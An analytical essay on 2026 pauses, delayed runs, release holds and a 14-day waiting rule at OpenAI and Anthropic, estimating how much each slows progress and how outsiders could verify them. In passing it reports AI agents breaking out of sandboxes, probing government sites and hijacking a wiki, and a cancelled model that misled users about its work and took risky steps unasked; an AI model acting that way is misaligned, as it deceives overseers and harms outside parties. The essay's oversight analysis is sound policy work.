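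How much OpenAI halted is unclear, partly because "with tool-use" could apply only to inference or to the whole list. If it applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, including pretraining, which would be a full training pause. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI stopped only training that involved tools, and pretraining could continue because a model in pretraining just predicts text. OpenAI's later announcement slightly favours the second reading, because the company said it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" and did not mention pretraining.

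The halt went beyond a training pause in one respect. OpenAI's staff do much of their research with agents, and a broad stop on tool use would have left them without the best of those agents for several days. But the halt was well short of a research pause, because staff could still have used less capable models, and the announcement did not stop them from designing experiments, preparing data or training smaller models.

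OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped one run. It "subsequently" decided on a wider halt, at some point before the public announcement on 25 September, so the wider halt lasted between six and eleven days. Only the original run is known to have been stopped for the full 11 days, and it never resumed.

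OpenAI had said in September that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and the company itself decided when it had met that condition. Meanwhile, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found before restarting. This is reasonable evidence that the company used the time for the stated purpose, although the account comes from OpenAI.

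The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 22 days after it happened. Someone who relied on the company's announcements would have thought the halt lasted four weeks, from 25 September to 23 October, when it lasted at most 11 days. A lab that announces a halt promptly but reports the restart late gets credit for a pause that has already ended. OpenAI may have wanted to finish its security report first, and software makers needed time to fix a flaw that the tests had uncovered, but the company could have published the restart date without revealing any flaw.

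Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If it does, it would be worth asking the company to give prompt notice of each restart.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. WPXI reported that the delay will continue if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January.

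This is a run delay. According to a Russian news report, Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale work was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic is also strengthening its RL environments and pretraining data during the delay. The stated aim is better alignment, but better data could also make the next model more capable.

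Anthropic announced this delay at or near its start, so outsiders have a chance to watch for signs of the missing run. But they need to know when the run would have begun, and "November to January" is too vague to establish that. A delay of exactly six weeks that ends in January implies an original start no earlier than 20 November. If Anthropic had planned to begin on 3 November, the true delay is at least eight weeks.

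On 26 October Anthropic published its IPO filing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. A base model is the model that pretraining produces, before RL begins.

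The two accounts could describe the same delay. Both concern pretraining a new frontier model, both mention protecting the weights, and "more than a month" is compatible with "at least six weeks". But on 26 October the planned November start was still in the future, so the filing can describe the same delay only if Anthropic had already decided to postpone the run.

The filing may instead describe an earlier delay. Reuters described the delay in the past tense and gave theft as the only reason, while Amodei gave alignment equal prominence. An earlier delay would also fit what Anthropic did in the spring, when it moved some researchers from pretraining and RL to security and safeguards. If so, Anthropic may have postponed the same model twice, which would make November an already postponed date. Or the filing may concern a different base model, which Anthropic has since trained.

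The wording makes an earlier, separate delay slightly more likely, but the evidence is thin. None of the news reports cited here on the November announcement connects it to the filing. The evidence therefore supports one well-documented delay and a possible second, and their lengths should not be added together. Anthropic could settle the question by identifying the model the filing refers to and giving the date its pretraining was originally due to start.

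Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on anyone else, so the filing was a poor guide to what the company would do next, at least in this case.

### Anthropic's 14-day waiting period

Amodei's November essay also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a new model, Anthropic may not use it to build more capable ones. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. The rule is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to produce the next.

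Profile.ru reports that Amodei described a period of 60 to 90 days as a promising proposal for the industry. The period in Anthropic's own rule is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

The rule would most constrain a lab that uses each new model for research from the day training ends. It would have little or no effect on a lab that would have spent two weeks testing the model anyway. Training also produces usable intermediate versions of a model, so a lab could easily satisfy the rule if the two weeks begin only when the final version is ready and earlier versions are not covered. Researchers can also keep using the previous model throughout, so if the new one is only a little better at research, they lose only that small difference for two weeks.

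Unlike the year's other measures, the waiting period should apply to every new model without a separate decision each time. It could therefore matter more than its length suggests if models become much better at research from one generation to the next.

### Models held back and models released

Anthropic's longest release hold was on Mythos, from February to June. Part of that period may not have been a hold, because Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview with RL in February. Since developing Mythos Preview, the company has also used its models internally to search for weaknesses in the isolated systems where it trains and tests AI.

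OpenAI's first hold of the summer, on Astra, was shorter. The company announced on 7 August that it would delay the model and was selling GPT-6 Astra by late September, so the hold lasted about seven weeks at most. Some Astra training was still under way on 18 August, and other Astra jobs were waiting for the security work, so OpenAI might have needed part of those seven weeks to finish the model even without the hold.

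OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs better on its own, but sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with risky steps without asking. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

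OpenAI described this decision as separate from the September training halt, which it had announced three days earlier. It hoped to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for later GPT-6 models, so it was giving up a product but keeping the most expensive part of the work.

A lab can also withhold a model from its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests did not catch. OpenAI added new tests and closer monitoring before restoring some access. While it lasts, such a pause restrains research more than an ordinary release hold, because researchers can't use the model either.

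The companies kept releasing new models throughout the period. Claude Fable 5 was generally available by the end of August, when OpenAI's largest RL run and some of Anthropic's RL environments were still on hold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, about six weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on its index of many benchmarks and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

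These releases don't show that any of the halts was false, because release dates reveal little about what a lab is currently training, and neither lab had promised to stop releases. But customers saw steady progress in a year when both companies halted parts of their research.

### Delays that had other causes

Models were often late or missing before anyone attributed this to safety. In late 2024, large models that outsiders had expected from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not appeared. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects the explanations offered at the time. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

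Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024, then removed the date from its website. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported instead that Anthropic had finished the model and found that it performed well. It said the company then used the model to generate training data and score the answers of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved significantly as a result. Selling the smaller model made commercial sense because large models cost more to run.

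If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic finished 3.5 Opus, did not sell it, and used it to improve other models. To an outsider, that would have looked exactly like a release hold, though the reason was different. A lab has much more to gain in 2026 than it did in 2024 by giving safety as the reason for a late model. A company whose training run is late because the data is poor or a data centre isn't ready can now describe the delay as caution, and investors may reward it.

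There is no direct evidence that either lab did this. OpenAI's September halt followed a documented incident, and the summer halts followed break-ins that both companies had already disclosed. Anthropic's November delay is harder to judge, because no incident prompted it and part of the work is preparing new, more secure computing clusters. If those clusters would not have been ready in November anyway, much of the delay would have happened without any decision to slow down.

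Similar incidents at other labs did not always lead to a reported halt. KTVU's list of the year's events includes break-ins by Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse during cybersecurity tests, but no halt in training at either company. Google took longer than OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose its incident, which happened in May. It did so on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### The cases compared

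The table lists the halts, delays and release holds by date. "Partial" means a measure covered only some of the training that a full training pause would stop.

| Case | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | When the public learned | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | February to June | Release to customers | Research, including internal use of the model | Unclear | Release hold |
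| Anthropic: environment freeze | About a month from April | Changes to RL environments | Probably RL on existing environments | 31 August, over four months after it began | None of the four kinds |
| OpenAI: RL halt | Two weeks, probably from 20 July | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and other research | 18 August, 29 days after the shutdown | Partial training pause |
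| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | On hold by 18 August; current status unknown | One run | Smaller-scale training | 18 August | Run delay |
| Anthropic: risky RL environments | Several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk environments on unreleased models; some cybersecurity tests | Probably other RL | 31 August, 32 days after the first incidents were disclosed | Partial halt of RL |
| OpenAI: Astra | 7 August to late September at the latest | Release to customers | Some training and testing of the model | 7 August | Release hold |
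| OpenAI: September halt | From between 20 and 25 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Work on smaller models; possibly pretraining | Halt: 25 September, five days after the incident. Restart: 23 October, 22 days late | Training pause, or partial if pretraining continued |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Release to customers | Plans to reuse its base model | 28 September | Release hold, in effect a cancellation |
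| Anthropic: delay in the filing | More than a month; dates unclear | Pretraining of a new base model | Unclear | 26 October | Run delay, possibly the same as the next |
| Anthropic: next frontier model | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of one model | Smaller-scale research | 30 November, at or near the start | Run delay |
| Anthropic: 14-day rule | Announced 30 November | Use of each new model to build more capable ones | Alignment, security and safety work; use of older models | 30 November | Waiting period |

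## Estimating how much a halt slows progress

Anthropic's postponed pretraining run will start at least six weeks late, but the AI Futures Project expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The delay is so much shorter mostly because other research continues in the meantime. How much a pause slows a lab therefore depends on how much of the lab's progress came from the work it stopped.

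### How labs divide their compute

Estimates usually start with OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts R&D compute that year at about $5 billion. Press reports used by Epoch AI put inference at $1.8 billion, presumably mostly for customers. On those figures, R&D took nearly three-quarters of the total. Most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

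Newer figures are less complete. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, of which the projected R&D spending would be a little over half. The R&D share may have fallen as OpenAI gained customers, or the two estimates may count different things.

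The only more detailed split is an illustration. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, gives an example of what a frontier lab might disclose. In it, 66% of compute contributes to capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. Another 19% only serves customers, 4% runs classifiers that look for misuse, 4% goes to other research and 7% is idle. These figures are not measurements of any lab, although the 66% is close to the estimates for OpenAI.

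Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs take 10% to 23% of R&D compute. If R&D takes 66% of a lab's compute, final runs use roughly 7% to 15% of the lab's total. Their share of the arithmetic performed is probably somewhat larger because, as Epoch AI notes, labs keep chips busier in final runs than in experiments. But the share may be smaller at a frontier lab, which needs more experiments than a follower that can copy ideas others have already shown to work.

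These are averages over long periods. A pretraining run may occupy far more of a lab's chips while it is under way, and postponing it frees all those chips at once. If the lab gives them to researchers with a queue of experiments, part of its research speeds up, but if it uses them to serve customers, research continues at about the same speed.

### Why stopping research has a larger effect

A lab's models improve because it trains them with more compute and because its researchers find better methods. Postponing a training run temporarily holds back the gains from compute, while stopping research holds back the gains from both.

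*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simple mathematical version of this argument. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In the paper, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments. Since time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, the paper concludes that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizon. Compute here includes both experiments and training, so a lab that postponed one training run and gave its chips to experiments would hardly have changed the total.

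The paper's assumptions rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If that can happen, the research that continues during a run delay matters even more than the paper implies.

### The AI Futures estimates

The AI Futures Project's figures come from a computer model that the group described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. The core of the model is a multiplication:

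effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency is the capability a lab gets from each computing operation. It grows faster when the lab puts more experiment compute, human labour and AI labour into research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. As AI models become better researchers, they add to the research effort, and this feedback produces the period of very rapid progress that forecasters call takeoff.

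A six-week run delay briefly slows the growth of training compute and leaves the feedback nearly untouched. A waiting period acts on the feedback itself, because researchers have to work with an older and weaker assistant. Lifland gives these median setbacks for two milestones:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
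| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The first milestone is delayed by roughly the length of the waiting period, and the second by nearly twice that. The delays presumably accumulate because each generation of models arrives late, which delays its use in developing the next.

So the 14-day rule delays the full automation of research about five to seven times as much as postponing the run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities. But this comparison overstates the rule's advantage. Anthropic postpones its run once, whereas the 14-day figures require it to follow the rule throughout takeoff, and it has adopted the rule only as an experiment.

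Lifland also calls it generous to assume, as the longer period does, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. But Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could improve its internal model in small steps, none significant by itself, and never have to wait.

Lifland describes the waiting-period figures as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. The group thinks its run-delay figure is slightly low, likely in part because the formula multiplies software efficiency by all the training compute a lab has ever used. This treats a new, more efficient method as if it improved models the lab had already finished. To get the gain, the lab has to use more compute to train with the new method, and postponing a run delays that training.

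The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. Its 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, and by August 2026 its members' median forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2030. The delay from a halt is easier to estimate than an arrival date, because many errors shift the forecasts with and without the halt equally. Still, "two to three days" is much more precise than the inputs justify, and it is safer to read it as "days, probably not weeks".

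The group wants a pause in all AI research and development, so a low estimate for the effect of only delaying runs helps its case. But in the same model, Anthropic's 14-day rule has a larger effect than its length would suggest.

### A formula for the setback

Suppose a lab normally makes one day's worth of progress each day. It then stops some of its work for D days, and a share s of its normal progress continues. By the end it has made s × D days' worth of progress instead of D, so:

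setback = D − (s × D) = (1 − s) × D

For Anthropic's delay, D is at least 42 days. A setback of two days implies that s is 1 − 2/42, or about 0.95, and a setback of three days implies about 0.93. Anthropic would therefore make 93% to 95% of its normal progress during the delay. These percentages are derived from the AI Futures estimate, so they are not independent evidence for it.

The table shows how the effect of a 42-day halt changes with s. The last column assumes, only for illustration, that the lab later recovers a third of the lost time.

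| Share of progress that continues (s) | What it might represent | Setback at the end of the halt | Setback after recovering a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release hold | 0 days | 0 days |
| 0.93 to 0.95 | A run delay, on the AI Futures estimate | 2 to 3 days | 1.3 to 2 days |
| 0.5 | A halt that stops half of all progress | 21 days | 14 days |
| 0 | A complete research pause | 42 days | 28 days |

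Amodei appears to assume a lower value of s, since he expects smaller-scale research to make up only some of the delay. If "some" meant a third, the setback would be 28 days. He may have meant the delay to the next model rather than the delay to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much of its recent improvement came from new pretraining runs.

The share s also changes during a halt. In the first few weeks, researchers have many promising ideas to test at small scale. After several months, they need results from a large run to learn which of those ideas still work at that scale, so s should fall. With s fixed at 0.95, the estimated slowdown from a six-month delay in large runs is only nine days, which is probably far too low.

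OpenAI's September halt lasted at most 11 days, so by the formula the halt itself set the company back by at most 11 days, whatever it covered. Discarded work adds to that, and OpenAI did abandon the run in which the incident occurred. D is the delay relative to the baseline, so it is zero if the run could not have started any sooner even without the halt.

### Catching up after a halt

A lab may make up lost time once it resumes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses this problem for government limits on training compute. It defines an overhang as how far the leading labs could quickly raise their models' capabilities once they were free to do so. It argues that lifting a limit leads to rapid progress only if the limit ends suddenly (or someone evades it) and progress can largely return to where it would have been without the limit.

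The formula can include the extra speed after a halt. A lab that works at r times its normal speed for T days recovers (r − 1) × T days. For example, a lab that was 21 days behind and then worked 25% faster for 40 days would recover 10 of those days.

Whether a lab can go faster after a halt depends on what was limiting it before. New chips still arrive on schedule during a halt. If a lab's compute triples in a year, as OpenAI's budget has, it grows by about 13% in six weeks. Methods also improve if research continues. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13% more out of each operation. Together, these gains would give the late run about 29% more effective compute than the original run would have had. A lab that had also stopped its research would gain only from the new chips and whatever it could learn from rivals.

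Help from the lab's own AI models is different, because a research pause delays those models too. If a lab's speed depended only on how good its current models were, a complete six-week pause would delay every later milestone by six weeks.

A lab can also prepare for the restart. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one way to enforce a pause, which is to require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The group mainly worries that companies would generate training data early and save it for later, and that their staff would keep making models cheaper to run. An outside company could also do some of the work and send back the results, so the group would bar labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

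Critics of the 2023 letter made similar arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which reviews that debate, reports that most people expected labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big run, so a six-month training pause would not have delayed them. The critics also expected hardware to keep improving during a pause, so that progress would jump when it ended. That would be more dangerous than gradual progress, since developers would have less chance to find problems in weaker systems first.

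The argument about hardware is weaker for a six-week halt than for a six-month one, because much less hardware accumulates. But timing matters even for short halts. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period begins may not give people more time during that period, and could give them less.

### Lost lead and delayed capability

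Amodei judged the six-week delay by how far it could set Anthropic back against its rivals. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he called the extra time "very substantial in a race" in which leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, six weeks is nearly half of that gap. He put US companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones, and six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that lead.

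He and the AI Futures Project could both be right. A lead is the gap between one lab and its rivals, and a lab can lose it without slowing the arrival of dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic held back Mythos for up to four months, it gave up much of its lead over other companies' products, but its researchers already had the model. Conversely, if every frontier lab stopped all research for six weeks, dangerous capabilities would arrive up to six weeks later and no lab would lose its lead.

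When one lab halts alone and its rivals carry on as before, the halt delays the first dangerous model by no more than that lab's lead. Suppose the leading lab is 30 days ahead and a research pause sets it back by 42 days. The second lab then reaches the dangerous level first, 30 days after the leader would have without the pause. The other 12 days of the setback affect only the lab that paused. If that lab was not in the lead, its halt would not delay the first dangerous model at all.

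This assumes that rivals make progress independently, and many of them don't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output), reuse of methods that US labs have already proved, and theft. The AI Futures Project puts the current US lead at four to eight months but thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if US labs stopped. Both estimates suggest that a US halt would shorten the lead by less than the length of the halt.

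ChinaTalk's analysis also shows why a release hold can affect rivals differently. If US companies keep new models from the public for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap between US and Chinese labs may stay the same or even widen. An American competitor that builds models without copying gains ground in the market during the same hold.

How much of a lead a lab or a country can accept losing depends partly on how nervous its leaders are. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be before it can slow down, and getting no clear answer. "Very substantial" is therefore a reasonable description of what Anthropic may be giving up, but it is not evidence that the delay makes anyone much safer.

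### Caps on R&D compute

A cap on R&D compute limits the share of its computing that a lab may spend on capabilities research, whether on one large run or on thousands of experiments. In Larsen and Dean's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for misuse classifiers and non-capabilities research each rise from 4% to 11%. They estimate very roughly that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for the runaway phase of AI-driven research, by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

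Advocates prefer caps to halting individual runs mainly because caps cover experiments, which take most of the compute. A lab under a cap can't make up for a halted run by giving its chips to researchers. It can still use those chips to earn money, so a cap may be easier to sustain than a complete halt. Like a limit on operations, a cap also applies to something countable.

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a lab can't greatly improve its models with its non-capabilities compute.

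A cap on compute for capabilities research can be as strict as people want. The AI Futures Project's August plan suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The group assumed that the safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The strictest cap, which would require all compute to serve customers, would effectively be a pause.

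A percentage cap on capabilities research permits more compute as a lab grows. If total compute triples each year, a lab that cuts its capabilities share from 66% to 20% has less than a third of its former capabilities compute at first, but is back to the original amount after about 13 months. It would still be well behind where it would have been without the cap. To keep the amount fixed, the permitted share would have to fall by two-thirds every year.

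Other proposals differ in when the limit applies and how firm it is. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on single training runs only as a backstop against evasion. It argues for adjustable limits because nobody knows in advance when slowing down will matter most. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would wait until automated AI research passed a danger threshold, then encourage companies to move compute and staff to serving users or to safety.

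Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather slow AI down by restricting the internal use of new models than by capping compute. Lifland and Dean replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026, posted under the forum names elifland and romeo). They rate caps as about as good as long waiting periods or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Caps slow a lab immediately, while waiting periods have more effect later, and they would ideally use both.

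The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that a constant percentage cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. A waiting period is better timed, because it slows a lab more when each new model is a much better researcher than the last.

How much compute researchers need is also uncertain. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources to develop, the compute needed doubled each year, which suggests that a cap would get tighter over time. But Barnett's analysis led him to doubt that compute caps alone would be enough. He studied only pretraining, and most of OpenAI's recent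 progress came from later stages. If small experiments remain productive in those stages too, a 15% cap would delay progress by less than the year that Larsen and Dean expect.

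## Reading what the lab says

Estimating the effect of a halt requires knowing what stopped, for how long, and what the lab would otherwise have done. In 2026 almost all of this information came from the labs' own announcements, so the first step is to see whether an announcement is detailed enough for anyone to check.

### What a statement has to contain

A lab that wants others to be able to check its pause should state nine things:

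1. the scope, meaning which kinds of work stop (pretraining, RL, small experiments, the use of agents for research)
2. the models and sites covered, including rented data centres
3. the planned date that the lab is giving up
4. the date the halt starts
5. the minimum length
6. the exceptions
7. the condition for resuming, in terms that an outsider could apply
8. the person or body that decides whether the lab has met that condition
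9. a promise to announce the restart within a fixed time

The last item takes a lab almost no effort to provide. Without it, outsiders have to guess from the lab's silence, which is unreliable. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story.

The table applies the list to OpenAI's statement of 25 September and Anthropic's of 30 November. "Missing" means that press accounts of the statement do not mention the item.

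| Item | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly: training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use", a phrase with two readings | Yes: pretraining of one model |
| Models and sites | Partly: "our most capable models", without names; no sites | Partly: the next frontier model; no sites |
| Planned date given up | Missing for any run due to begin during the halt | Partly: "November", without a day |
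| Start | Missing: only the date of the incident | Partly: again only "November" |
| Minimum length | Missing | Yes: six weeks |
| Exceptions | Missing | Yes, in broad terms: smaller-scale research continues |
| Condition for resuming | Yes: close the gap and finish further security tests | Partly: enough progress on safety and security by January |
| Who decides | Partly: OpenAI, with no named person or body | Partly: Anthropic, with no named person or body |
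| Promise to announce the restart | Missing | Missing |

Anthropic did better than OpenAI, leaving out one item rather than five. This is partly because Anthropic had time to plan its announcement, while OpenAI was responding to an incident that had happened five days earlier.

OpenAI caused confusion by not naming the models whose training it had paused. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) described the halt as covering OpenAI's "latest" models, and a reader would naturally have assumed these included GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release within weeks. But OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of them, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The halt therefore applied to more capable models that outsiders could not identify.

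The halt may also have had an unstated exception. OpenAI made further red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses) a condition for resuming, and it used teams of AI agents to do this. If those agents ran on its most capable models, OpenAI was using those models with tools while that use was supposed to be halted. The exception would have been sensible, but OpenAI should have listed it.

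OpenAI had been clearer in August, when it wrote in a post about its summer halt, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." Stating the limits of a halt this directly prevents more misunderstanding than a long description of what has stopped.

The weakest part of Anthropic's statement is the condition for resuming, which depends on the company's own judgement of its progress in January. According to Mathur, Amodei gave one figure, more than 18,000 internal security issues found and fixed, but without a target that number doesn't show how close Anthropic is to being ready. OpenAI's condition for proceeding with its largest RL run has the same problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but doesn't give an amount.

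Anthropic has used firmer conditions internally. Axios reported that when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year, each team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic could publish similar criteria for the postponed run, leaving out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI has since set out how it would argue in writing, with evidence, that training a new model is safe enough. If it published this argument, called a safety case, before each restart, outsiders could compare the evidence with the condition it had announced.

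### The baseline problem

Tech Trenches raises a more basic objection to Anthropic's delay, which is that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the delay and the original plan. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts.

This problem is worse for a postponed run than for an interrupted one. In September, OpenAI stopped jobs that were already running, and its computers should have kept records of the stop that an inspector could examine months later. A run that has not begun leaves little record beyond a calendar entry.

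Calendar entries are also often optimistic. Suppose a lab planned to begin a run on 16 November, but the data and the computing cluster would not have been ready until 14 December. The lab announces a delay for safety and begins on 4 January. The run did start seven weeks late, but only three of those weeks resulted from the decision to wait. A baseline therefore needs evidence that the lab could have kept to its plan, such as a finished dataset, a working cluster and staff assigned to the run.

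A lab could put the planned date on record without revealing it. Every quarter it could publish a cryptographic hash of its training schedule, a short string of characters computed from the document. If the lab adds random text to the document first to prevent guessing, the string reveals nothing useful about the schedule, but anyone who later receives the document can confirm that it is unchanged. If the lab then announced a delay, it could release the old schedule as proof of what it had planned, though not that the plan was realistic. The lab would have to publish exactly one hash each quarter, because otherwise it could prepare several schedules and reveal the most flattering one.

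It is too late to do this for November. The best remaining evidence is whatever Anthropic wrote down at the time, including messages, job reservations and readiness reviews. An outsider would need access to the company to see it.

The pretraining delay disclosed in the October IPO filing makes Anthropic's claim slightly more credible. Even if it was not the delay that Amodei announced in November, the company had told investors about a delay before it had an essay to promote. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, concludes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

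### What the law penalises

That reply is only partly right, because the law punishes some false claims about a pause much more readily than others.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company if its registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive. Rule 10b-5 applies to statements made anywhere, including essays and social media posts. But investors suing under that rule have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result.

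Both rules mainly protect people who paid too much for their shares, so they deter a lab from hiding a costly delay much more than from inventing one. Anthropic disclosed its delay as a risk, warning investors that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times (2026). If Anthropic had invented the delay, its models would have been further along than investors believed, and few investors would have had losses to sue over.

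In the November essay, Amodei presented the delay as a sign of higher standards, and the share price rose that day. Investors who bought shares because of a false claim might have a case under Rule 10b-5 if the price fell when they learned the truth. A 1995 law protects many of a listed company's forecasts from private lawsuits if they come with adequate warnings. That would help Anthropic if it said pretraining would begin in January and pretraining did not begin then. But a claim that the company had planned to start in November is about the past, so the law would not help if that claim were false.

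The lab in the seven-week example above would be harder to punish, because it did have a plan for November and did change it. If it gave safety as the only reason when the cluster was also late, an investor could argue that it had told a half-truth. Proving that would take internal records, and someone would first have to suspect that the lab had left something out.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC would therefore have to show that the supposed pause mattered to customers. Some people do choose an AI model because they trust the company to be careful, but most customers are buying help with their work, so this would be difficult to show.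 Under the general ban on deception, the FTC also usually cannot fine a company until the company violates an order the FTC has already obtained against it.

California's SB 53 fits the problem best. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not mislead the public about whether it does. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer that falsely claimed to have paused to protect its model weights would probably violate the law.

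But the state's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its IPO. A fine that small would matter mainly because a court would have found that the company misled people about safety.

### Ranking statements by the cost of lying

The table runs from the statements that are cheapest to falsify to the most expensive.

| Kind of statement | What a lie could cost |
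|---|---|
| Executive's post | Securities and consumer law apply, but posts are often too vague to prove false |
| Company blog | The same law applies; the wording is usually more precise, so a lie is easier to prove |
| Published safety framework | California can also seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for breaking the framework |
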